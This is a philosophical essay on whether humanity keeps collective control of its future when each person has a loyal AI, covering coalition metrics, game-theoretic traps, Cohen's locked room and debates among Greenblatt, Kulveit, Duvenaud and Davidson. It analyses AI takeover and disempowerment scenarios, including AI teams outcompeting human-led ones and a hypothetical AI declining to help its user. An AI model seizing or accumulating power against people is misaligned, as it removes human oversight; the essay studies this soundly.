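If we count only who casts the votes, an AI that represents Maria faithfully still counts as a loss for humans. As with the man with the savings, that count is mistaken if Maria would notice a choice she didn't want and could stop it. In that case, we should still count her as a human member. Otherwise the AI holds the seat, even if its votes suit her. Moon and Boudreaux also want organizations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, including whether they have kept the necessary expertise. That test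 is more directly relevant to Maria's case than the number of seats humans hold.

The opposite error is also possible. If five humans each ask the same AI how to vote and always follow its advice, they still form ten all-human coalitions, so the composition metric would show no loss of control.

Another problem is the model's end state, which Moon and Boudreaux define as "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices" and intend as a point of irreversibility against which to measure the erosion of human agency. If the committee switches to a unanimity rule, its only decisive coalition is all five members together. That coalition is minimal, because dropping anyone would leave it unable to decide, and it is decisive for every choice. The committee therefore fits the definition, although all its members are human and each has a veto.

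A human dictator fits the definition too, and so does an AI dictator. The definition of the end state doesn't distinguish these cases, but the size and composition metrics can, since the single coalition consists of five humans in one case, one human in another and one AI in the last. Boudreaux's claim in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that in the end state "the AIs are in control" therefore requires the further assumption that the coalition consists of AIs.

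The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, when there are at least three options, any voting rule that meets certain reasonable-looking conditions makes one member a dictator. The rule must always produce a consistent ranking, whatever the members prefer. It must respect unanimous preferences, and it must compare any two options only by how members rank those two. Adding these conditions would rule out the unanimous committee, because the single coalition would have exactly one member. But it would also rule out majority rule, the healthy starting point, because majority rule can produce the circle of clinic, school and park.

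The simplest fix is to specify the coalition's members as well as the number of coalitions. Even then, unanimity would not be an ideal rule for humanity, because it lets each member block a decision but not stop a process that nobody decided on. If governments had to agree unanimously before limiting automated armies, any one of them could block the limits and let the armies keep growing.

People can also lose joint power without anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues describe how AI-generated fake evidence can swamp courts. The judges keep their votes and no AI joins the bench, but the judges become less able to decide cases correctly. In an extreme case, such as a committee whose orders nobody carries out any more, no coalition would be decisive. Humans would have as little control as under an AI dictatorship, but the outcome would not match the end state, which requires a decisive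 coalition.

### Getting what people want

Kulveit and colleagues start with whether people's wants are satisfied, since their broad sense of "alignment" concerns what humans want "(individually or collectively)". The words in brackets cover both the distributive and the collective reading of a claim about humanity. An economy could satisfy travellers' individual wants for cheap flights while denying nearly all of them the stable climate that they all want.

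People may also have no definite collective preference. Whichever building the committee chooses, a majority would prefer a different one. Such cycles of majority preference could be common among eight billion people with far more options, which gives some mathematical support to Revel and Pénigaud's claim that the collective will is indeterminate.

Many wants are not like this, since hardly anyone wants to starve or die in a war. For these, it makes sense to ask whether outcomes match what people want, but a good match would not prove that people are in control. Revel and Pénigaud recall Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), in which a computer called Multivac takes in everything humanity has produced, briefly interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. If Multivac works well, people might get the government they would have elected, but they would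 have no way to remove that government if Multivac made a mistake.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between people having control and people getting what they want. They call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They connect control to satisfaction by claiming that systems that no longer depend on people will tend to drift away from what people want. One could accept that people would lose influence but doubt that their wants would go unsatisfied, for example because a well-designed AI government might keep serving them.

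Relative disempowerment, where people stay rich but lose influence, is the clearest case of individuals doing well while humanity loses collective power. Almost all economic activity might go into vast computing infrastructure and calculations that no human could understand. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss, however well people live, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose. This judgement makes sense only if collective power matters for its own sake, or as protection in case the system later stops providing for people.

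Outcomes can also match wants because something has changed the wants. This is the collective version of the earlier worry about a woman whose AI shapes her wishes. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on its algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. This is one experiment on one platform, and people's politics shift for many other reasons. But it suggests that a system through which millions of people get their news could bring what they want closer to what they are going to get. Outcomes would then match wants closely, but the match would not show that people were steering.

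### Who has a share

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a government avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it. A citizen whose side loses should be able to attribute the loss to bad luck rather than to the will of someone with power over her.

Equal sharing is an odd mixture of the distributive and collective readings, because each person has a share in control that people exercise together.

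People can have joint power without equal shares. The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states, and a substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Leaving abstentions aside, the smallest coalition that can pass a decision consists of the five permanent members and any four of the ten elected members. Each permanent member belongs to all 210 possible coalitions of this kind, while each elected member belongs to only 84. Because humans hold every seat, a count of humans and AIs would not show this inequality. Shares are even more unequal among the people living in those states, since some can vote out their governments and others can't.

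Shares can also stay equal while joint power declines. On the committee with two AI members, each human still belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions, as before the AIs joined. The humans remain equal to one another, but they now need an AI's vote unless all three of them agree. The five members of a panel that everyone ignores also have equal shares, though their decisions have no effect. So a claim of equal shares means little without a claim that people can settle something together.

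Full equality of control is probably too much to require for "humanity stays in control", because "stays" implies a condition that already holds, and the world has never come close to equality. But without any condition on how control is shared, the claim would be no stronger than the some-people reading. A more modest condition would be that no small group can decide everything alone and that everyone has some share. Even that would exclude many present-day governments, but it would also exclude a future in which the heads of a few AI companies made every important decision.

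The philosopher Adam Bales's (2024) classification of disempowerment helps separate these losses. As Chin and colleagues summarize it, AI systems may dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get desirable things, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in determining humanity's future. A comfortable population under Multivac would be disenfranchised, and arguably dominated, but might be able to get nearly anything it wanted in daily life. Moon and Boudreaux use "disenfranchisement" differently, to mean that fewer humans take part in decisions, so a human dictator could cause it without AI by dissolving parliament.

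### An agency score without a population

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a single number for effective human agency at time t:

H_agency(t) ∈ [0, 1].

A value of 0 means that humans have no meaningful agency, and 1 means that they have strong effective influence. Permanent disempowerment requires both a low value and the loss of every realistic means of restoring human influence, so a period of heavy dependence on AI that people could still end would not qualify. This distinction is useful and is consistent with Moon and Boudreaux's advice to test whether humans could take decisions back.

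But the number doesn't show whose agency it measures. Billions of people might share power over law and the economy, or one president might command every AI while nobody else has any say. Human influence is strong and effective in both cases, so both might score 0.9. The score could even rise as most people lose influence, if better AI increases the president's influence faster than it reduces everyone else's.

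Sienicki and Sienicki call the number conceptual shorthand rather than a calibrated scale. They concede that it leaves unresolved how influence is distributed among people and which decisions people can still contest, and that a practical assessment would have to specify both. Without those details, the score could be high even if the collective reading were false. A usable measure would have to name the people and the decision. For example, it could assess how far Indonesian voters can change the rules on automated hiring, or whether the states with the largest armies could still agree to shrink them.

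## Whether control by each person implies control by all

Someone who expects loyal AI to keep humanity in control could argue like this:

1. Each AI does what its principal wants.
2. Each person is a principal.
3. So humanity stays in control.

If both premises are true, every person has an AI that does what she wants. This is the distributive reading at its lowest grade, obedience. If the conclusion means no more than that, the argument is valid but not very interesting. The collective reading is about wages, laws and armies, which neither premise covers.

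An argument is invalid if its premises could be true while its conclusion was false, so one imaginary case is enough to refute it.

### Ten states with obedient AI

Suppose the world consists of ten states, each treated as one person with one perfectly obedient AI. Each state can keep decisions about its army and economy in human hands or delegate them to its AI. Delegating raises a state's payoff by 3, because it can then act faster than its rivals. It also lowers every state's payoff by 1, including its own, because the world becomes harder for anyone to slow down.

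If k of the other nine states hand over their decisions, a state that makes its own decisions ends up at −k. A state that hands its decisions over ends up at 3 − 1 − k, or 2 − k.

| Other states that hand over | Result for a state that keeps its decisions | Result for a state that hands them over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

A state does 2 better by handing over control than by keeping it, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way and hand over control, each ends up at −7, instead of the 0 each would have had if none had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

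No AI disobeyed anyone, and smarter advice wouldn't have helped. If a ruler asked her AI for the best move open to her alone, an honest AI would correctly recommend handing over control. Even if it explained the whole trap to her, that would still be her best move. Chin and colleagues allow for cases like this when they observe that the mere development of AI can put human organizations at odds with one another.

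The trap arises only when a state's gain is larger than the harm to itself but smaller than the total harm to all states. With two states, both would end at 1 and be glad they had handed over. With three they would break even, and with four or more they would lose. Real states may not face payoffs like these, and if one state's use of AI mostly benefited the others, the result could be very good. The example shows only that obedience doesn't guarantee that the result is good or that it was chosen.

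Now suppose the ten states sign a treaty with inspections and a fine of 4 for handing over. A state would gain 2 by breaking the treaty but be fined 4, so nobody breaks it and each ends at 0. The treaty penalizes one of a ruler's options, which is why she signed, but it doesn't remove that option, and her AI still does whatever she tells it to. Individual control of AI is therefore the same at −7 as at 0, and an observer who knew everything about it still couldn't tell which of the two outcomes had occurred.

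A bad result like −7 doesn't by itself show a loss of control, because people can be in control and choose badly. But all ten rulers prefer 0, and none of them can reach it alone. Without the treaty, they can set 0 as a goal but can't reliably reach it, so they lack joint control.

### The missing premise

Adding a premise would make the argument valid. The simplest is "if each person directs an AI, then humanity steers shared outcomes", but this only restates the disputed step. A more informative premise would be that people who each direct an AI can together decide shared outcomes and ensure that their decisions hold. In the world of ten states, that premise is false before the treaty and true after it.

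An argument can leave out a premise without being fallacious. "It's Sunday, so the bank is closed" depends on an unstated premise about when banks open. Someone who says that everyone will have a loyal AI and humanity will therefore stay in control may also have a premise in mind, perhaps that AI representatives will negotiate treaties quickly and cheaply. Experiments with AI negotiators can help test that premise. Even if it is false, she has committed the fallacy of composition only if she thinks that control by each person is enough by itself.

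One way to find out is to ask what would change her mind. Suppose she learned that AI representatives could never make their principals keep a bargain. If she had been relying on treaties, she would have to reconsider. If she replied that this didn't matter because everybody would still have a loyal AI, she would be committing the fallacy. A critic who accused her of the fallacy in the first case would miss the real disagreement, which is about whether the treaties would work.

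A related problem arises for groups of AI systems. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment "does not generally compose". He reasons that if developers need separate evidence that a group of individually aligned systems is aligned as a whole, then the guarantee for each system has not carried over to the group. Developers would need further evidence once the group began to deal with people and institutions.

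Großmann cites experiments by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the written constitution of Anthropic's Claude. Organizations of several such agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but did worse on ethical criteria. He also cites De Marzo and colleagues, who count an agent as aligned when it follows its own default position. Pressure to conform could drive a whole population of these agents to the opposite position.

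Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. A sceptic could therefore blame the bad group behaviour on flaws in the members. The ten-state example avoids this objection by assuming perfect obedience, but it isn't evidence about real systems. Großmann also sometimes drops the word "generally" and writes that alignment does not compose. This is too strong, because a few failures don't show that aligned systems never form an aligned group.

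### Cohen's locked room

In the 1980s, philosophers debated much the same inference about workers rather than people who own AIs. In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen asked whether workers under capitalism are forced to sell their labour. He imagined ten people who all stay in a room with one locked door and one heavy key, though any of them may take the key and leave. The door will let only one person out before it shuts for good.

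Cohen concludes that each of the ten is free to leave but that they are collectively unfree, because each one's freedom depends on the others not using theirs. He thought workers were in a similar position. There are more routes out of the working class than workers trying to take them, so each worker is free to leave, but the class as a whole cannot. Ehring (2020), in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, describes this as an ambiguity in the word "proletariat", since workers need not be coerced in the distributive sense but are in the collective sense.

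The ten states could all keep their decisions in human hands at once, and a treaty would get them to do it, whereas the prisoners could not all leave the room even if they signed one.

Loyal AI could put people in either position. Suppose automation puts 100,000 dispatchers out of work, and few of them apply for the 1,000 vacancies elsewhere. Each dispatcher's AI can truthfully tell her that she could get one of those jobs. This is good advice for any one dispatcher, but it can't work as a plan for all of them because only 1,000 could be hired.

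Cohen's critics disagreed about where he had gone wrong. George Brenkert denied that each worker is free to leave the working class. Cohen defended the claim in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985), again arguing that there are more routes out than workers trying to take them. This dispute is about workers' actual circumstances, so even if Brenkert is right, the room example still shows how each person can be free to leave when the group as a whole is not.

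John Gray objected that Cohen's reasoning implies unfreedom almost everywhere. The subscribers to a telephone system can't all use it at the same moment, but nobody thinks this makes them an unfree class. Gray is right that "each can, but not all at once" describes many harmless arrangements. Anyone who applies Cohen's point to AI therefore has to explain why the particular outcome that people can't all achieve at once matters to humanity's control.

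Frank Hindriks argued that only groups able to make decisions as groups can be free or unfree, and the ten prisoners are not such a group. Humanity probably isn't one either. But even if a group can't be free or unfree, there can be outcomes its members can't bring about together, such as all ten prisoners getting out.

Other philosophers have tried to explain what is wrong with the room without mentioning collective freedom. In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Andreas Schmidt defends the view that a group's freedom is just the aggregate of its members' freedom. He argues that freedom is valuable primarily to individuals. He also asks which groups would count if group freedom were more than this aggregate, since one woman may belong to a social class, a church and the set of everyone with her surname.

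On this view, each prisoner must be less free than she would be in a room with an ordinary door. Matthew Kramer argues that this is because she can leave only by trapping the others, and a harmless exit is a more valuable option. Schmidt replies with a variant in which nine of the prisoners are justly convicted felons and the tenth is innocent. If she leaves, the others merely serve the sentences they deserve, so leaving is not a moral burden for her. But she must wait two hours before leaving, and if any of the others leaves first, she will be locked up for life. She still seems unfree during those two hours, and Kramer's explanation doesn't account for that.

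Schmidt concludes that the prisoners are unfree because they dominate one another. He draws on Pettit's idea that a person is dominated to the extent that someone else has a power to interfere with her that she doesn't control. Each prisoner could take away nearly all the others' freedom by walking through the door. Telephone subscribers have hardly any such power, because only a large number of them calling at the same time could keep someone off the line.

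If Schmidt is right, the trouble in Cohen's case affects individuals as well as the group, and a sufficiently detailed distributive claim might replace the collective one. The ten states suggest that this would not work for AI. Each state can impose a loss of only 1 on another, and the nine others don't act as a body, so by Schmidt's standard their power over a tenth state is more like that of telephone subscribers than that of prisoners. Yet together they impose a loss of 9 on it. Among eight billion people, each person's power over any other could be negligible while the combined loss was just as serious.

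Schmidt was not writing about arms races, and he accepts that his account of the room doesn't fully explain the position of workers, whom employers dominate more than other workers do. For them he also relies on Ian Carter's point that a worker trying to rise has fewer options she can exercise together than someone born rich, and is less likely to succeed than the rich person is to stay rich. An individualist could similarly say, correctly, that each of the ten states lacks the power to secure a tolerable result, but the states can remedy this only by acting together.

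### What separate abilities add up to

Individual control does imply something about groups, and Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, offers a way to say exactly what. In his coalition logic, [A]φ means that coalition A can guarantee that φ is true, whatever everyone outside A does. A coalition can be one person or everybody. One of the rules is

([A]φ ∧ [B]ψ) → [A ∪ B](φ ∧ ψ), where A and B have no members in common.

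If A can guarantee one thing and B can guarantee another, then A and B together can guarantee both. For example, if Maria can make sure her savings are in bonds and Ahmed can make sure his flat is warm, then together they can make sure of both.

Each of the ten states can guarantee that it keeps its own decisions in human hands. By the rule, these abilities combine one after another, so the ten together can guarantee that all of them do, and therefore can guarantee 0. They have this joint ability even without a treaty, but they end at −7 because they don't use it.

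Pauly's logic can't predict whether a group will use a joint ability, because he leaves the players' preferences out of his games. Li and Ju (2024) state in *A minimal coalition logic* that an action can be available to a group even if the group doesn't know it is, doesn't want to perform it, or would break the law by performing it. A defender of the argument about loyal AI can therefore claim that individual control gives people some joint abilities, but to establish joint control she still has to show that people could reliably use them.

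Joint abilities of this kind also include only what the separate abilities add up to. If everyone can direct her own savings, all savers together can direct all personal savings. This gives them no say over the size of armies, unless governments depend on those savings and the savers could refuse to buy government bonds. Knowing that the savers' AIs obey them isn't enough to tell whether they could refuse, because that also depends on public finance.

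Under another of Pauly's axioms, all the agents acting together can guarantee any possible outcome. This makes "we could do it if we all agreed" true of every possible future. Li and Ju object that some outcomes depend on chance even when everybody cooperates, as when two players throw dice. AI raises another difficulty, because "all the agents" has to include any AI systems that act independently. Humans would then be only part of the full coalition, and the axiom would not show that they could guarantee any outcome by themselves.

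Li and Ju also think the rule for combining abilities is too strong as a general description of what people can do. Two people in a room with one chair can each sit down, but they can't both sit. Two workers trapped with a leaking container of toxic gas and one mask can each put it on, but they can't both wear it. One could defend the rule by redescribing these actions as trying to sit or trying to put on the mask, since people can always try at the same time. Li and Ju answer that every joint action would then be available, yet it makes perfect sense to say "they can't both sit".

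The chair doesn't refute Pauly's rule, because neither person can guarantee sitting whatever the other does. A prisoner in Cohen's room can't guarantee leaving either, since somebody else may reach the key first. The disagreement is about what "can" means. In Pauly's logic, I can do something if I can do it whatever others do, and abilities of that kind combine. Li and Ju's weaker logic requires only that the others could do something that would leave my action open to me, and such abilities may not combine.

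Promises about AI can easily rely on the weaker sense. For example, Großmann points out that public institutions have relied on comments and legal filings being slow and costly to produce, and that AI can make them so quick and inexpensive that they overwhelm the offices that receive them. Each citizen's AI might get her objection read as long as few other people's AIs were writing objections. "Everyone will be able to contest the decision" would then be true of each citizen separately, but not of all citizens together.

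### Who decided the whole?

Official records could show that a human being made every important decision about AI without showing that human beings had decided the overall direction. Readers could easily infer the second claim from the first, but the inference switches the order of the quantifiers "every" and "some". It is like inferring that some woman is the mother of every child because every child has a mother.

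Let D be the set of decisions, let w be the overall result they add up to, and let M(x, d) mean that x made decision d. The records show that

∀d ∈ D ∃x ∈ H: M(x, d),

or that for each decision there is some human who made it. Collective control would require something like

∃G ⊆ H: M(G, w),

or that there is some body of humans who decided the overall result. Moving from one formula to the other involves two changes. Instead of a possibly different person for each decision, there is now a single body, and that body has decided the whole instead of its parts.

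A planning committee might approve 400 houses over twenty years, one at a time and each for a good reason, and leave the town with no fields. It would have made every decision without ever deciding that the town should have no fields, and most of its members might have voted against that.

In a cumulative sense, the people who made the decisions produced the whole between them, as the six frogs swallowed twelve ladybirds between them. The ten rulers produced −7 in this sense, but they didn't decide on it, because they never had the chance to choose between −7 and 0 as a group. The treaty conference gives them that choice.

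A law requiring a human signature on each decision an AI makes would therefore secure only the first formula, since ten rulers could each sign the decision to hand over their own power. It could still be a good law, because it would give people someone to hold responsible and might stop some bad decisions.

### From the whole back to the parts

We can also reason from the group to its members and ask whether, if humanity has lost control of its future, each person has lost control too.

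People can lose control together without each of them losing control of her own AI, since the ten rulers kept control of theirs. Nor does everyone have to be worse off in her own affairs. If a president gains command of every army, people together lose a power that he acquires. Someone who has always lived under a dictatorship may lose nothing, because she had no share in that power to begin with.

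One inference of this kind is valid, however. In coalition logic, a larger group can guarantee whatever any smaller group within it can guarantee. So if all human beings together can't guarantee that armies shrink, no smaller group can, and neither can Maria. This inference is valid because only the group changes, while the outcome stays the same. Someone who concludes from the same premise that Maria can't direct her own savings has changed the outcome too, and commits the fallacy of division.

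Inferring collective loss of control from individual loss is less reliable. When Maria loses a dispute because Ahmed's AI is better than hers, she loses some control over her affairs and he gains some, but people together don't necessarily control less than before. People may also be able to settle a question together even if no individual can settle it alone, as on the five-person committee.

People can gain collective control by giving up some individual control. When the skippers of a fishing fleet agree to quotas, each loses the freedom to catch as much as she likes, but together they gain some control over whether there will be fish in ten years. The ten states did something similar when they agreed to the fine.

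Collective control still depends on what individuals can do. A group's joint action consists of one action by each member, so if every member has only one option, so does the group. People who could no longer vote, strike, refuse an order or withhold their money might each still live comfortably, but they could not combine these actions to exert collective control.

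## How optimistic writers use the two readings

Optimists about gradual disempowerment seldom claim that humanity as a whole would steer its future. Most argue either that each person would be well served or that at least some people would stay in power, and the more careful writers say which they mean. When they switch from one reading to another, the switch is usually easy to miss because only the meaning of a small word such as "we" or "people" changes.

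### Who "we" are

Ryan Greenblatt, who worries more about misaligned AI, has defended the optimistic view of gradual disempowerment at length. In an online exchange about *Gradual Disempowerment*, he claimed that the problem wouldn't be existential if developers solved single-single alignment. People would ask their AIs what to expect from different ways of running companies and governments. If the AIs predicted that one of these ways would totally disempower humans, he wrote, "we'll do something else".

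That "we" could mean the people who asked, in which case the sentence is about whoever has both a good AI and enough power to reorganize a company or a government. It could also mean humanity, in which case he is assuming that people can change course together once their AIs have warned them. Kulveit asked him who the "we" would be, and imagined an honest AI telling its user that avoiding disempowerment would take a massive reform of government, then declining to help because government-aligned overseers were watching it, and offering mental health advice instead.

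Greenblatt added in brackets that "problems that require coordination to resolve might not be like this". This is a large exception, since the ten rulers with obedient AIs had a coordination problem that honest advice didn't solve. But it also means he doesn't commit the fallacy of composition, because he doesn't claim that good advice for each person solves every kind of problem.

The rest of his argument relies on self-interest. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their power. With good advice, they would recognize changes that threatened it and vote against them. He thinks hardly any of them would put an AI in charge of their organization and align it to a mission instead of to themselves. If a few organizations went astray anyway, everyone else could take them to court. He expects that selfish behaviour, without coordination, "will still result in (some) humans having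 most power".

The word in brackets makes this the some-people reading, and Greenblatt holds to it throughout the exchange. He says that a typical person shouldn't find his view reassuring. He concedes that, in principle, everyone's pursuit of power could harm others so much that they all ended up with almost nothing, but he doesn't see a plausible way for that to happen and doesn't think the paper provides one. His disagreement with the pessimists is therefore empirical.

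A critic in the same exchange used a small model to show how this could happen. Two teams of humans and AIs, A and B, compete for a week, and only the more powerful team survives. The humans in A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in B do the same but insist on staying in charge. The critic predicted that A would survive but its humans would no longer be in power.

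Greenblatt replied that staying in charge need not put B at much of a disadvantage. If alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does and still let its humans decide how to use what it gains. Keeping those humans alive would take a tiny fraction of the resources. B would then have almost a 50% chance of winning a winner-takes-all contest.

He also worked out roughly what happens if alignment isn't solved. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 3 months. B spends one month on alignment, which works half the time. B wins only if it began more than a month ahead and the work succeeds, so its chance is

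2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6,

a third of what it was. Greenblatt accepts that this is a serious loss but classes it as a failure to align AI, not as gradual disempowerment.

His reply seems right about B's humans, provided they can tell whether their AI is still deferring to them and can stop it if it isn't. But he assumes for simplicity that governments and everyone else do nothing, so a victory for B would leave power with one company's humans, which satisfies the some-people reading but not the collective one.

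### A representative for every human

Greenblatt (2025) makes a properly distributive claim in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. He recommends an AI representative for "every human" and thinks that this "would resolve most of these concerns", which are that most people would lose their power, or even die, once their labour had no value. Since he is worried about what happens to most people individually, it is natural for him to propose a remedy for each individual.

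He makes this conditional on the representatives being aligned to their users, good enough to compete with other AIs, and available before people have lost their influence. To help meet these conditions, he would require AI companies to give outside firms deep access to their models, so that many firms could compete to offer AIs loyal to the user.

A representative could invest its user's money as skilfully as anyone else's AI, so that she kept her share of the world's wealth. It could also warn her when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy.

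A person's AI can invest her savings for her alone. The warning, however, is about control of a democracy, which voters have together, and a voter who learns that they are losing it can't get it back by herself. Greenblatt supplies part of the missing premise when he says that better public awareness would let people negotiate, perhaps on their AIs' advice, "while they still have power". He also thinks that AI-assisted contracts and coordination would be good, but he gives them low priority because they seem hard to advance now. So he has some idea of how individual representation could help people keep collective control, but he spends much more of his effort on the representatives than on how they would reach agreements and keep them.

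The word "current" also qualifies his conclusion that the problem would be mostly resolved if representatives helped people "wield their (current) power effectively". A pensioner with some shares and a vote has power for an AI to wield, but a migrant worker with neither has very little. An excellent representative could preserve the worker's share of the world's wealth while that share stayed close to zero.

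One commenter pressed this point by asking what an AI could do for a menial labourer whom robots had outclassed and who had nothing to bargain with. The commenter also thought the timing could never work, because until AI is very capable, a corporation's lawyers will use it better than an ordinary person can, and by the time skill in using it no longer matters, ordinary people will already have lost. A government could also insist that every representative be loyal to its laws first, then rewrite the laws.

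Another commenter replied that this treats the powerful as a single group. Politicians and companies have to win support from rivals who want different things, and some of those rivals would defend the representatives. This is a fair objection to the idea that everyone in power would conspire to dismantle the representatives, but it doesn't answer the question about the labourer.

One commenter went further than Greenblatt and argued that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem corrigibility would solve. "Corrigible" usually describes an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, but the commenter meant something stronger: an AI that works as "an extension of the user" rather than as a separate agent. Using one would be like having prosthetic legs, while using an independent agent would be like being carried in a sedan chair.

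This is a purely distributive reading. A woman whose AI extends her own thinking is less likely to approve plans she doesn't understand than one whose AI simply obeys her. But the commenter offers no bridging premise from individual to collective control. If each of the ten rulers had such an AI, they would all be cleverer, but each would still be 2 better off by handing over decisions.

Greenblatt agreed with the commenter but saw that the paper would not. As an optimist trying to understand his opponents, he wondered whether the paper doubted that everyone would get an aligned AI, or held that people would lose power even if everyone did. He guessed the latter. His question clearly separates the distributive reading from the collective one.

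### Diplomats and monkeys

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, confirmed the guess. He thinks fully aligned personal representatives won't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. He added that he wasn't certain, and that he could change his mind depending on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

He gave the example of several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. Better diplomats might find a settlement that human ones would miss, but they might also race to make binding threats first, as when one driver in a game of chicken throws her steering wheel out of the window so that the other has to swerve. Or a state with a weaker diplomat might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal because it feared that its rivals had included a clause that would ruin it later.

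Duvenaud's other example is a population of monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human advocates who argue for them honestly. But the people who make the money in the city don't work for monkeys, and some organizations pursue only their own growth. Over time the advocates become a small and powerless constituency. Governments tax the forest and companies bid for it. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent.

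The monkey story is more memorable than the arms race, but it is a weaker argument against representatives. Only some of the monkeys have advocates, and much of the city answers to no monkey. Greenblatt could say that the monkeys lose because the conditions he set weren't met. In the arms race, by contrast, every state has a loyal diplomat, so any failure would come from how the states interact. Duvenaud leaves open whether they would fail.

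Optimists have an answer to comparisons with monkeys. In a separate discussion, Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that no part of the human economy exists to supply monkeys with goods and services, whereas an AI economy would develop by supplying people. That is true at first, but pessimists and optimists disagree about whether it would stay true once people were no longer useful.

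### When companies and states have AIs too

Kulveit set out his own objections in a June 2025 post, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He asks readers to imagine that humans currently have 60% of the agency in the world and that corporations and states have 20% each, though he stresses that the numbers are only illustrative. He then supposes that every person gets an aligned AI, and asks whether corporations and states get AIs as well.

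Anyone who assumes that only individuals will gain AI has to explain why the organizations that pay for most of it would go without. If those organizations have AI too, theirs will probably be much stronger, since they can spend more on computation. A person suing a large company today may face better lawyers, but they are still human and she may outwit them. A cheap personal AI would probably lose to the best one the company could afford to run.

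A little arithmetic separates the two readings here. Suppose AI doubles what individuals can do and quadruples what corporations and states can do. Humans go from 60 units of agency to 120, and corporations and states go from 20 each to 80 each. The human share is now

120 / (120 + 80 + 80) ≈ 43%.

Each person could truthfully say that AI had made her twice as capable, even though people's combined share had fallen from 60% to less than half.

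Kulveit thinks that equal computing power wouldn't be enough to prevent this. A corporation can design its AIs to share information and pursue a single strategy, while the AIs of a million customers serve a million different sets of goals. He concludes that people need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens", though he would still rather have representatives than not.

One reader objected that personal AIs could coordinate too, and much better than human negotiators do, at least if their users shared the same values. This is an important bridging premise, but it depends heavily on the condition about values. Customers who all want a refund from an airline easily meet that condition, while citizens arguing over taxes don't.

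Another reader asked why companies would do things that were catastrophic for their shareholders. This is in effect an objection to counting humans and corporations separately. If people own the corporations and vote for the governments, some of the 40% that Kulveit gives to organizations is human agency. How much depends on whether owners and voters can direct these organizations. Greenblatt believes that many can, but Kulveit replied that even chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they are supposed to lead.

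Kulveit reports that his research group tried to study this by having AIs of different strengths bargain with one another, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. He thinks anyone who hopes to rely on representatives should be extremely curious about the results. Those who don't should be just as curious, since he admits that the outcome is unclear and offers his view as a bet.

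In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine warn that states and companies may stop caring about people they no longer need. They want to make institutions more democratic, but they don't expect this to last by itself, so they also want technology that keeps individuals economically relevant. Their argument runs in the opposite direction to Kulveit's, which is in effect that personal AI needs a good state. Drago and Laine think a good state needs people whom AI has made valuable. Both views could be right, in which case it isn't safe to rely on either remedy first.

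Greenblatt doubts that general efforts to make people working with AI more productive would do much, because the economy already offers huge rewards for that work. These efforts would also speed up AI progress, so they might not much lengthen the period in which people are still useful.

### Seeing the problem and responding to it

Davidson asks, "Can't we respond to gradual-disempowerment problems as they emerge?" A sudden coup or AI takeover might leave no time to react, but a slow decline would show people what was going wrong, and by then they would have powerful AI to help them.

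"We" here has to mean people acting together, since no one person can respond to the decline of a whole economy. Davidson supports the claim by saying that if everyone were losing everything, "the incentives of all humans to solve this will be extremely large". But an incentive is something each person has separately. All ten rulers had an incentive to end at 0, and all ten ended at −7. If that sentence were his whole argument, he would be assuming, without giving a reason, that people will act together because each of them has an incentive to solve the problem.

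He also thinks coordination would be manageable because few parties have to agree. Governments can regulate companies, only a few states lead in AI, and there are few big AI companies. Truthful AIs would tell the leaders what was coming and help them strike deals. He expects the leaders to face one another repeatedly, which can make cooperation stable.

The ten states' payoffs show how repetition helps. Suppose that they agree to keep decisions in human hands and that, if one cheats, all the others hand over decisions from then on. The cheat gets 2 in the first round and −7 in every later one, instead of 0 throughout. If a state values each round at a fraction d of the round before, cheating doesn't pay when

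2 ≤ 7d / (1 − d), or d ≥ 2/9.

Even fairly short-sighted rulers would keep their word, but only if the others would notice cheating and there would be a next round. A state that gained a decisive military lead in the first round would have no later rounds to fear.

This is a proper bridging premise. Davidson finds it hard to see how Trump, Xi and the heads of AI companies could lose their power, but he accepts that nearly everyone else might lose theirs. In the worst case, he suggests, the leaders could upload their minds or wait in a bunker while their AIs competed fiercely outside, then take charge of what the AIs had won. Humans would still be in control on the some-people reading, but few of the people outside the bunker would agree that "we" had responded.

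He makes a similar argument about money, again openly. If AIs earn no wages, or only enough to cover their running costs, all the spare income goes to owners of capital, who are human, so the human share of wealth doesn't fall. But he adds that those owners may be only a small fraction of humanity, and that the human share could stay constant even if one person owned all of it.

Davidson therefore treats gradual disempowerment mainly as a way of thinking about concentrated power and misaligned AI, not as a separate risk. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He says this is a rough estimate after a couple of days' reading.

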